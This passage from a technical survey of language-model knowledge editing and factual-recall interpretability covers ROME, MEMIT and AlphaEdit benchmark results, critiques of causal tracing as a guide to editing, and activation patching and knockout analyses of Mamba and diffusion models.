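| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
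| MEND (a trained editing network) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Specificity was 78.1% before any edit, so ROME lowered it by less than three points. On GPT-J, ROME reached 99.9% efficacy, 99.1% generalisation and 78.9% specificity. The average gap between the two objects' probabilities is more informative than these percentages. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the new object led by 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt, so the model did output it. On paraphrases the lead was 62.7 points, so the model could still have failed to output the new object in many cases, despite the 96.4% score.

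Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18 of 48, which was among the layers causal tracing had identified. They took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME handles one fact per update, and repeated updates damage the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, with which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) inserted up to 10,000 facts together. They stack the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the gaps between desired and present outputs in $R$, and compute

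$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the estimated covariance of the old keys times a constant that sets how much the old associations count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT treats an error on a new fact like an error on an old one and minimises the total. In the small example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula would give $(1.42, 0.56)$. The new key would return 1.3, short of the desired 2, and the old key would return 1.42.

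MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, because no single layer seemed to account for factual recall on its own. The researchers chose this range by causal tracing with the MLPs disabled. MEMIT first finds the vector that the residual stream should have at the subject's last token after layer 8. Then it edits the layers in ascending order, with each supplying an equal share of the change still needed.

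On CounterFact, ROME's scores began to fall at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, the same as guessing between two answers. MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for specificity. Specificity before editing was 83.5%. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and the sport an athlete plays was difficult to edit with every method.

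MEMIT works less well when edits are made one after another instead of in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied single edits in sequence to GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, facts about similar subjects deteriorated steadily and the model lost earlier edits, although it lost about a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME. Eventually the model collapsed suddenly under both methods, and with ROME a single edit could disable it.

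### AlphaEdit and its reproduction

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting the directions in which an edit may change the matrix. Let $K_0$ hold the keys of the knowledge to preserve, which they estimate from 100,000 facts. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, the matrix returns exactly the same values for all those keys as before. To obtain such an update, they compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keep those with eigenvalues near zero, and project the update onto the space that they span, called the null space. With $P$ as the projection matrix, the update becomes

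$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Here $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also meant to protect, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large updates. In the small example, the null space is the second axis, and without the penalty AlphaEdit would give $(1, 1.75)$ exactly. If the memory also stored a fact under $(0, 1)$, the null space would contain only the zero vector, and AlphaEdit could not make the edit.

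In a real MLP the eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it also covers only the sampled keys. The scores below are for 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits on LLaMA3-8B. The last row comes from Suresh and Hariharan's independent reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026).

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
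|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| ROME | 64.40 | 61.42 | 49.44 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| AlphaEdit, reproduced | 99.25 | 93.40 | 68.96 |

AlphaEdit was far better than the older methods, and the reproduction confirmed its scores on all three original models. But specificity fell by more than 20 points, despite a proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged. The proof applies to the keys in $K_0$, and similar subjects evidently have keys that it does not cover.

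Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models generated incoherent text. This was partly caused by a fault in the published code for generating text in batches. When they replaced that code, the unedited models produced coherent text again, but the edited ones did not. They could not establish whether the editing itself or another fault in the code was responsible. In either case, a model can score highly on all three measures and no longer produce usable text.

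Results on newer models were uneven. AlphaEdit reached 99.80% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B and 97.45% on Llama 3.2 3B, but only 45.25% on Gemma-2-2B and 48.85% on Phi-3. Gemma-2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the value the edit inserts. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret. Phi-3 scored 46.35% before any edit, while the other models scored between 8% and 22%, so the test may not have worked on it.

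They then continued to 10,000 edits, well past the 3,000 of the original experiments, and measured efficacy along the way:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |

The edits may have used up the free directions, which would explain the drop at 5,000 edits but not GPT-J's return to 97.83%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The loss of general ability in LLaMA3-8B is clearer. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and it also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

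### Consequences that edits miss

A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome usually cannot answer the question "Which famous tower is in Rome?", though a person who learned that the tower had moved could. The edit responds to a key that the model computes when it processes "Eiffel Tower", and a question that never mentions the tower does not produce this key. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2022 and noted that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

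Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) report in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that published editors for ordinary left-to-right models still gain less than three percentage points on reversed questions. In such a model, the vector at the subject cannot reflect a relation that comes later in the text, and no key forms for the object. Diffusion language models do not have this limit, and Guo and colleagues found that the early layers of these models mix the wording of the relation into the vector at the subject. When they fitted an edit to many partly masked versions of a statement, in both directions, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B and from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B.

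Questions that need several steps cause similar failures. In informal tests on GPT-2 in 2022, an edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model answered English when the prompt named her, but still answered French when the prompt identified her only through one of her films. A plausible reason is that the edited layer never receives the key built from her name when the prompt only describes her. An edit to "cheese" affected some individual cheeses but not "fromage".

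Some consequences of an edit do appear in the text the model generates. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described Loch Lomond as part of the island's surroundings. The prompt named the island, so the edit took effect, and the model could then use the information about Scotland already stored in its weights. ROME thus changes what the model retrieves for a name, and later computation can use the result, but other stored facts that depend on the old one do not change.

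### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they traced the MLP layers, restoring five at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token as each layer's tracing effect. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at nine layers, starting each time from the original model, and computed a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

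At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. A regression showed how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

| Predictor | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits in that range succeeded. Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect explains about 0.1% more of the variance in edit success.

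The first figure needs some care because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The failure at the last layer therefore probably accounts for most of the variance explained by the choice of layer. Scores at the other layers varied too little for tracing to predict much. But a ceiling on one score cannot account for all of the evidence, because Hase and colleagues obtained the same result with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with tracing effects taken only at the subject's last token.

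They also tried to make editing more like causal tracing. Instead of inserting a false object, they erased the true one, strengthened it, or inserted the object the model produces when the subject is noisy. In a variant called Fact Forcing, they left the noise on the subject and edited the model to give the true object, which is close to what causal tracing does. They repeated these experiments with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. Tracing effects predicted editing success best for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, but even there, adding them to the layer as a predictor explained only about 3% more of the variance than the layer alone.

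To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a fact, and that training happens to put it in some of them. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override the others. ROME is well suited to this because it optimises $v^*$ so that the rest of the network produces the new object, whatever the other layers add. The alternative retrieval paths that Hochman and colleagues found in newer models are consistent with this explanation.

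### Replies and later evidence

Tracing may still help in choosing where to edit, even if it reveals little about individual facts. Hase and colleagues themselves credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, which is also where ROME works best. Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to find layers where edits worked well. Many editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, edits the six adjacent layers with the largest summed tracing effects.

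Averages over many facts do not always lead to the best layers, however. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using a variant of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that was best for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer scored at least 0.987 in all three models, and the best layer for each fact scored 1.000. The hardest dataset, WikiBio, was the most informative:

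| Choice of layer (WikiBio) | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

Editing the layer chosen by tracing scored 14 to 17 points lower than editing the best single layer. Datta and colleagues also found a good single layer using a separate set of facts, so trial edits on a sample are a practical alternative to tracing.

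Traces of individual facts are also unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts, and the peak fell at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt. If the peak marked where the fact is stored, it should stay at the same layer when the wording changes.

Other results are more favourable to tracing. In the diffusion model LLaDA, Park and Jo found a rank correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in a version of Gemma3 that also processes images. Layers chosen by tracing scored 75.01 on one measure of generalisation, against 70.90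 for the last three layers. The last layers are a weak baseline, though, since ROME fails at the last layer of GPT-J too. These results suggest that tracing can help an editor avoid poor layers, but not that it finds the best one.

### What a successful edit proves

The same findings limit what editing can reveal about where facts are stored. If an edit at layer 6 changes the answer, then the weights in layer 6 can control the answer. The original fact may still be stored elsewhere, since the edit could have added a new signal that overrides it. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output.

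Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how misleading a successful edit can be. Their experiment was on truthfulness rather than single facts. Starting from an earlier method, they trained classifiers on the outputs of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and selected the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads had little effect. This looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special.

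Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple direction with the best edit they could find by training. Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers, but so did editing the 16 random heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were each as effective. The original difference between the selected and random heads had therefore come largely from the quality of the edits. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special role, but the success of the edits can't establish it.

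An edit can still be evidence of where a fact is stored if it works clearly better in one place than in others, and if the edits elsewhere are equally well optimised. ROME's layer-by-layer results in GPT-2 XL partly meet this standard, since edits generalised best at middle layers and at the subject's last token. In Mamba, three large projections could each hold a fact, so the comparison has to cover matrices as well as layers and tokens.

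## Which parts of Mamba carry a fact while it is recalled?

In 2024, Sen Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to trace facts through Mamba-2.8B. They found the same two sites already known from GPT-2 XL, the subject's last token in the early to middle layers and the prompt's last token in the late layers. Determining what each of Mamba's components contributes was harder, largely because each block multiplies its two branches together.

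### Tracing 400 facts

The 400 facts came from six relations in the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues built: the city a place is in, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and a product's maker. The researchers ran the same tests on Pythia-2.8B for comparison.

The corrupted prompt replaces the subject with another one from the same relation that has a different answer. For example, "Michael Jordan professionally played" becomes "Pelé professionally played", which the model completes with "soccer". Clean activations from the Jordan run are then copied into the Pelé run. The indirect effect here is the share of the lost probability of the original answer, "basketball", that this restores, so 1 means full recovery.

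The researchers added no noise, so noise can't have produced Mamba's early site. But the swap can't reveal components that represent only "athlete", because Jordan and Pelé are both athletes.

The researchers restored the residual stream $h$ one layer at a time, but restored the block output $u$, the scan output $y$ and the gate $g$ across ten neighbouring layers together. They did the same for the MLPs and attention in Pythia, where restoring a single layer showed hardly any pattern. Ten layers make up 16% of Mamba's depth and 31% of Pythia's, so the widths of the peaks in the two models are not directly comparable.

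| Restored activation | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, residual stream $h$ | strong | strong |
| Mamba, block output $u$ | strong | strong |
| Mamba, scan output $y$ | weak | strong |
| Mamba, gate $g$ | very weak | weaker still |
| Pythia, MLP output | clear effect | no clear effect |

As in GPT-2 XL, the early site is the main finding, since the late site is unsurprising. Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret the early site on their project page as a sign that the model stores the fact in these states. That goes too far if "stores" means keeping the fact between prompts, because the model recomputes $h$ for every prompt and only the weights persist. The early site shows where information that decides the answer is present during recall, but the weights that put it there could be in any layer below.

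### No counterpart to the MLP

In Pythia, restoring the MLPs helps at the early site but not at the late one, which makes them likely candidates for recall. In Mamba, the scan output matters at the late site, as attention does in GPT models, but no component matches the MLPs' pattern of helping only at the early site. The gate comes closest because its effect is larger at the early site, but that effect is very small.

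Some transformers also lack such a clear division. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced three multilingual transformers, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, and found that both MLPs and attention mattered at the late site in all three. EuroLLM's MLPs therefore act at both sites, as Mamba's block output does. In transformers built on Qwen, Choe and colleagues found more of the early effect in attention than in the MLPs. Mamba looks less unusual beside these models than beside Pythia.

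A Mamba block multiplies $y$ by $g$ before applying $W_o$, which may explain the rest of the difference. Restoring $y$ alone multiplies Jordan's scan output by Pelé's gate, and restoring $g$ alone does the reverse. Neither product need resemble the one from the clean run. Suppose that in one channel $y$ and $g$ are both 1 for Jordan and both 0 for Pelé:

| Restored | $y \otimes g$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 × 0 = 0 |
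| $y$ only | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| $g$ only | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Both, or $u$ itself | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Each branch seems useless when restored alone, although the channel needs both. Real activations are rarely this extreme, but any such dependence makes $y$ and $g$ look less important at the early site than they are. A weak effect from restoring $g$ alone is therefore poor evidence that the gate matters little. Restoring $u$ avoids the problem because it restores the product of the two branches.

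### Cutting one path at a time

Sen Sharma and colleagues also adapted the severing test from the work on GPT-2 XL. They restored the clean vector $h$ at "Jordan" in one layer, but kept $u$, $y$ or $g$ at that token fixed at its value from the Pelé run. If the restored vector then loses its effect, that effect depends on the severed component.

In layers below about 27 or 28, all three cuts greatly reduced the effect at the subject's last token. Cutting $u$ reduced it most, then $g$, then $y$. The cuts mattered much less from about layer 28 upwards, a little over 40% of the way through the network, so the blocks at "Jordan" seem to have finished most of their processing of the subject by then. GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern, in which a clean vector in the lowest layers was of little use without the MLPs above it.

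The same test separates a transformer's components more clearly. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that restoring attention in the earliest layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, but severing attention there did not shift the curve. They concluded that early attention probably helps to recognise the name and is not important for recalling facts about it. In Mamba, severing either branch does harm, so the test cannot rule out a role in recall for either one.

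Every token before "Jordan" still comes from the Pelé prompt, so the only clean information that can affect $y$ at "Jordan" is the restored vector, which enters the scan at that token. Cutting $y$ removes what the block computes from this vector through $W_a$, and any change the vector makes to how the token reads the old state. The harm from cutting $y$ therefore does not show that "Jordan" needs information from other tokens at this stage, since there is no clean signal from "Michael" to interrupt. The cut also leaves open the path from "Jordan" to later tokens, which runs through the recurrent state and not through $y$ at "Jordan".

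This reading of the result fits the block's design. Without its convolution and scan, a Mamba block is a gated MLP, and $y$ and $g$ are its two halves. Disabling either half should impair recall, whether or not information is moving between tokens.

### The change near layer 46

At the prompt's last token, restoring $h$ has almost no effect in any layer up to about 46. Just above that layer the effect jumps to 1.0, and the vector at "Jordan" stops mattering. The information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé therefore reaches the last token within a few layers, about 70% of the way through the network. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that the division is sharper than in Pythia. The curve is an average over 400 facts and would rise gradually if they moved at widely different depths, so most of them must move at nearly the same depth.

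About 18 layers separate the point where "Jordan" needs little further processing from the point where the last token takes over. This is consistent with a model that retrieves the sport at the subject and moves it to the last token later. But a jump in the answer's probability does not show whether the last token received the sport itself or information from which the model could still work it out.

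In the severing test at the prompt's last token, cutting $u$ or $y$ in layers 47 to 50 considerably reduced the effect of the restored vector. If the vector had already contained the answer in usable form, cutting the blocks above should have done little harm, so the last blocks may still be turning its information into "basketball". But the drop could also occur because a severed component takes its values from the Pelé run, and in these layers those values may favour "soccer". The test can't distinguish between removing a useful computation and adding a rival answer.

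### Does the evidence point to $W_o$?

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude from the severing test that $W_o$ plays the largest role at both sites, but the ranking does not establish this. Cutting $u$ also cuts everything that $y$ and $g$ contribute to that token's residual stream, since both reach it only through $u$. Cutting the whole block should therefore cause a larger loss than cutting one branch, whatever $W_o$ does.

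They tried to isolate $W_o$ by subtracting the indirect effects of $y$ and $g$ from that of $u$:

$$\mathrm{IE}_u - (\mathrm{IE}_y + \mathrm{IE}_g)$$

The subtraction cancelled the high values at the late site but left a clear effect at the early site, which the researchers took as confirmation that $W_o$ mediates recall there. But the subtraction assumes that the effects of the two branches are additive, and the block multiplies the branches. In the one-channel example above, the remainder is $1 - (0 + 0) = 1$ even if $W_o$ passes the product on unchanged. The remainder at the early site may therefore measure how strongly $y$ and $g$ depend on each other.

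More fundamentally, experiments that only copy activations between runs cannot attribute the effect to $W_o$ rather than to its input, because $W_o$ is the same matrix in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. Restoring the product $y \otimes g$ just before $W_o$ would give exactly the same $u$ as restoring $u$ directly, and so the same indirect effect. The same limit applies to the second matrix of a transformer's MLP, but there the module is a narrower target.

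The tests do support the claim that blocks up to about layer 28 use both branches to compute something at the subject's last token that the answer depends on. $W_o$ remains a reasonable candidate for an edit because everything a block adds to the residual stream passes through it. Patching cannot show whether edits work better there than in $W_a$ or $W_g$.

### How linear is the readout?

Hernandez and colleagues' method replaces everything between the subject's vector and the final prediction with a single linear map. Sen Sharma and colleagues built such maps for the 26 factual relations in the dataset, using five example subjects per relation. They searched for the best layer, scaling constant and matrix rank. In Mamba they searched only up to layer 48, because the subject's vector has little influence after that.

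The map gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of the 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, a difference too small to be meaningful. The readout is about equally linear in both models, even though the signal from "Jordan" to the prediction passes through a recurrent state, convolutions and gates in Mamba and through attention in Pythia. In both, the maps did poorly on relations with many different answers.

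The researchers suggest that Mamba, like transformers, represents different relations in different ways. For some relations, the subject's vector apparently already contains the answer in a form that one matrix can extract. For the others, the model may need a nonlinear step, or may retrieve the answer only later. Five examples may also be too few to fit a relation with hundreds of answers, so a failed map does not show which explanation is correct. The 50% threshold is easier for relations with few possible answers to meet, because guessing already scores fairly well. The result therefore concerns the form in which facts are available at the early site, and it does not help to choose between the three matrices.

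### Does reading left to right create the early site?

Mamba has an early site even though it has no attention or separate MLPs, so an early site requires neither. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the early site arises from predicting text from left to right, since a model that does this can recognise a subject only at the end of its name. They expect future left-to-right architectures to show the same pattern.

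Mamba and Pythia both process text from left to right, so comparing them cannot show whether this causes the early site. Testing masked diffusion models can, because they process text in both directions, so even the first token of a name can use information from the rest of the name. If left-to-right processing were the only cause of the early site, these models should not have one.

They do. Two of the four models in which Park and Jo found the early site in June 2026, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, are diffusion models, and each has a left-to-right partner of matching size. To trace the diffusion models, the researchers placed eight mask tokens after the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first of them. The table gives the height of the peak at the subject's last token as a percentage of the lost probability, with each model's facts split into thirds by how confident the model was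 in the right answer:

| Model | Reads | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | left to right | 72.6 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
| LLaDA-8B | in both directions | 17.7 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left to right | 72.0 | 68.9 | 77.0 |
| Dream-7B | in both directions | 33.6 | 34.1 | 52.6 |

The peaks are in the same place but are much lower in the diffusion models. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities, so differences in confidence do not account for it. In that comparison, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLPs, identified the same region in both diffusion models,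 so the weaker site is unlikely to be an artefact of tracing.

The evidence from diffusion models against the left-to-right explanation rests mainly on LLaDA, whose developers trained it from scratch on masked text. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so it could have inherited its early site from a left-to-right model. Most of the other diffusion models that Park and Jo tested also derive from earlier models. DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m started from left-to-right models, and LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained LLaDA. DiffuGPT-m, the smallest at 355 million parameters, was the only one with its strongest effect at the subject's first token.

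Results from mT5, an older kind of model, support the prediction. Its encoder also reads the whole prompt in both directions, and in 2024 Fierro and colleagues found a strong effect at the subject's last token through all the encoder's layers. The effect at the first token was only slightly weaker. However, they found no early site in the MLPs or attention of XGLM, even on English prompts, which does not fit the prediction for a left-to-right model. Left-to-right reading therefore does not guarantee an early site in a particular module, although the residual stream as a whole could still have one.

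Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, reached a different conclusion about LLaDA by tracing facts across the steps in which the diffusion model fills in its text. They found the strongest effect in the residual stream between layers 8 and 19, during the second and third of eight steps, and much smaller effects for the MLPs and attention. They argue that the early MLP site of left-to-right models disappears, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. It used only eight facts, all about invented people, and restored all of the subject's tokens together, so it could not show whether the last token had a special role. It also restored MLP outputs one layer at a time, which has little effect even in GPT-2 XL.

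### What explains the site instead?

A more general explanation is that a model looks up facts at whichever entity the prompt names, because that entity provides the information needed for the lookup. Guo and colleagues found good evidence for this in October 2026. When they hid the subject from LLaDA and asked it to fill in the subject with the object visible, the early site moved to the object. Restoring the residual stream at the object in the early layers recovered more than 90% of the answer's probability, while restoring it at the relation words had almost no effect.

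This explanation alone does not account for the last token of the name. In LLaDA, unlike in a left-to-right model, every token of the name can attend to the whole name and to the relation. Guo and colleagues measured how much this matters by limiting what the name's tokens could attend to in the first attention layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect when those tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, but 21% when they could attend only to the other tokens of the name. Early attention in LLaDA therefore does much more than put the name together, and what it adds is available at every token of the name.

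Edits confirm that the subject's last token is no longer the only place where an edit can work. In Guo and colleagues' test on 1,000 facts, edits at the subject's first token succeeded on 97.5% of the original prompts, against 98.2% for edits at the last. On paraphrases, the first token reached only 67.6%, against 82.1% for the last. Park and Jo found a larger gap in LLaDA-1.5, where efficacy was 68% at the first token and 95% at the last. Their standard was stricter because the model had to write out the new object, not just rank it above the old one.

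Guo and colleagues suggest that later tokens in a name collect more of the surrounding context even when the model doesn't force them to, though nobody has tested this directly. The last word of a name may also be the most informative one in many languages and datasets, as surnames often are. Either effect would give a bidirectional model a mild preference for the last token, while a model that reads left to right would have to rely on it.

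That weaker version of the left-to-right explanation fits the evidence best. It allows for an early site in LLaDA and mT5, and it would explain why the first token matters nearly as much in mT5 and why the peaks are so much higher in left-to-right models. Dream began as Qwen2.5, but after further training on masked text, its peak is far lower than Qwen's. That training changed more than the reading direction, so the direction may not be responsible for the whole drop.

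Reading order is therefore a plausible cause of the early site's position in Mamba, independent of recurrence. A model that carries earlier text in a fixed-size state needs to identify a subject by the end of its name at least as much as a transformer does. To separate the effects of reading order and recurrence, researchers would need to trace facts in a Mamba-style model trained to read in both directions. If its early site spread over the whole name, as in mT5, reading order would be the likely reason for the concentration at the last token in Mamba. If the site stayed at the last token, the recurrent layers might be contributing.

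## How does factual information move between words in Mamba?

Activation patching did not show how information gets from "Jordan" to the last token, whose state becomes more important to the prediction near layer 46 in Mamba-2.8B. In a transformer, a researcher could find out with knockout, which blocks the attention weights between chosen tokens. Mamba has no attention weights, but its recurrence contains numbers that play the same role.

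### Attention weights hidden in the recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these numbers by unrolling the recurrence. After three tokens, the state is

$$S_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

Multiplying by $C_3$ gives the output $y_3$, which is a sum with one term per token. In general,

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\,(A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$$

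The number $\alpha_{ij}$ corresponds to an attention weight, with $C_i$ as the query, $B_j$ as the key and $x_j$ as the value. The product of the $A$ terms, which the usual attention formula lacks, gives the share of token $j$'s input that remains after the model processes the tokens in between.

Take one channel with a single state value, and let $C_3 = 2$:

| Token | $A_t$ | $B_t$ | $x_t$ | State $S_t$ | Contribution to $y_3$ |
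|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4 | 2 × 0.8 × 1 × 3 = 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 = 3.7 | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 |

The recurrence gives $y_3 = 2 \times 3.7 = 7.4$, which matches the sum of the three contributions. Knocking out token 2's contribution by setting $\alpha_{32}$ to zero removes 4.8 from $y_3$ and leaves 2.6. The state stays at 3.7, so a fourth token would still receive the input from token 2. Token 2 also still affects how much older content reaches $y_3$, because the model computed $A_2$ from token 2, and $A_2$ halves what is left of token 1.

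Mamba-1 has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Blocking one link in a transformer causes the softmax to raise the other weights, whereas blocking one in Mamba-1 leaves the others unchanged.

Mamba-1 also has many of these weights. Each channel has its own, and each weight is a sum over the channel's state values, which decay at different rates. One layer of Mamba-2.8B has 5,120 channels with 16 state values each, which gives 81,920 terms for every pair of tokens.

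In Mamba-2, with its single decay factor per head, the decay separates from the rest:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (A_i \cdots A_{j+1}) \times (C_i \cdot B_j)$$

Dao and Gu write the whole layer as $(L \circ QK^\top)V$, where $L$ holds the decay products and $\circ$ multiplies element by element. This is the attention formula with a decay mask instead of the softmax. Each head has one such matrix, as in a transformer, and blocking a link means setting one entry to zero. The interpretation as attention is therefore more direct in Mamba-2, although its normalisation step before $W_o$ rescales what remains after a link is blocked.

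### The convolution leaks

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ links positions in the scan, but the four-token convolution has already mixed several words into each of the scan's inputs. Sen Sharma and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this undermines knockout in Mamba. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector $a$ at "Jordan" enters $x$ at "Jordan", "plays", "the" and "sport". Blocking the link from "Jordan" to "of" leaves open the links from the other three positions, which can each carry information about Jordan.

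An exact correction would subtract Jordan's share from those three positions too, but the SiLU function after the convolution makes this share ambiguous. Suppose that in one channel "Jordan" and "plays" each add 1 to the convolution's output. SiLU turns the total of 2 into 1.76, but it turns each 1 separately into 0.73, for a sum of only 1.46. The remaining 0.30 comes from the two words together.

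The total can still be divided among the words. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) treats this factor as fixed for the given prompt. The convolution, the SiLU and the gate can then be combined into one larger matrix of weights. In the example the factor is 0.88, so each word receives 0.88 and the shares add up exactly. These shares describe how the words contributed to the output, but not what would happen without one of them. If "Jordan" contributed nothing, the factor would also change, and the channel would output 0.73 rather than 0.88.

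In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) applied SiLU to each word's part separately, which gave the smallest error of the approximations they compared. They also trained Mamba models without this SiLU, which makes the division into parts exact, and these models performed just as well on their tasks. But the published Mamba models all have the SiLU.

Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried subtracting only the direct link between two tokens. Mamba-2.8B could often still use information from the blocked token, both when copying text and when recalling facts, so they switched to a less selective method.

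### Blocking everything a token sends

Their substitute method replaces $a_k$, the vector that token $k$ feeds into the convolution, with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Because the replacement comes before the convolution, no information specific to token $k$ can reach later tokens by either route in that layer. They did this in ten neighbouring layers at a time, for 700 facts from six relations, and measured the relative change in the right answer's probability.

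Blocking the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, cut the probability by up to 50% in the early to middle layers. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it most in the early layers and around layers 43 to 48. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute the early drop to the model assembling a name from its parts, and the later one to the subject's information moving to later tokens. The second explanation fits the patching results, in which the last token became the most influential near layer 46.

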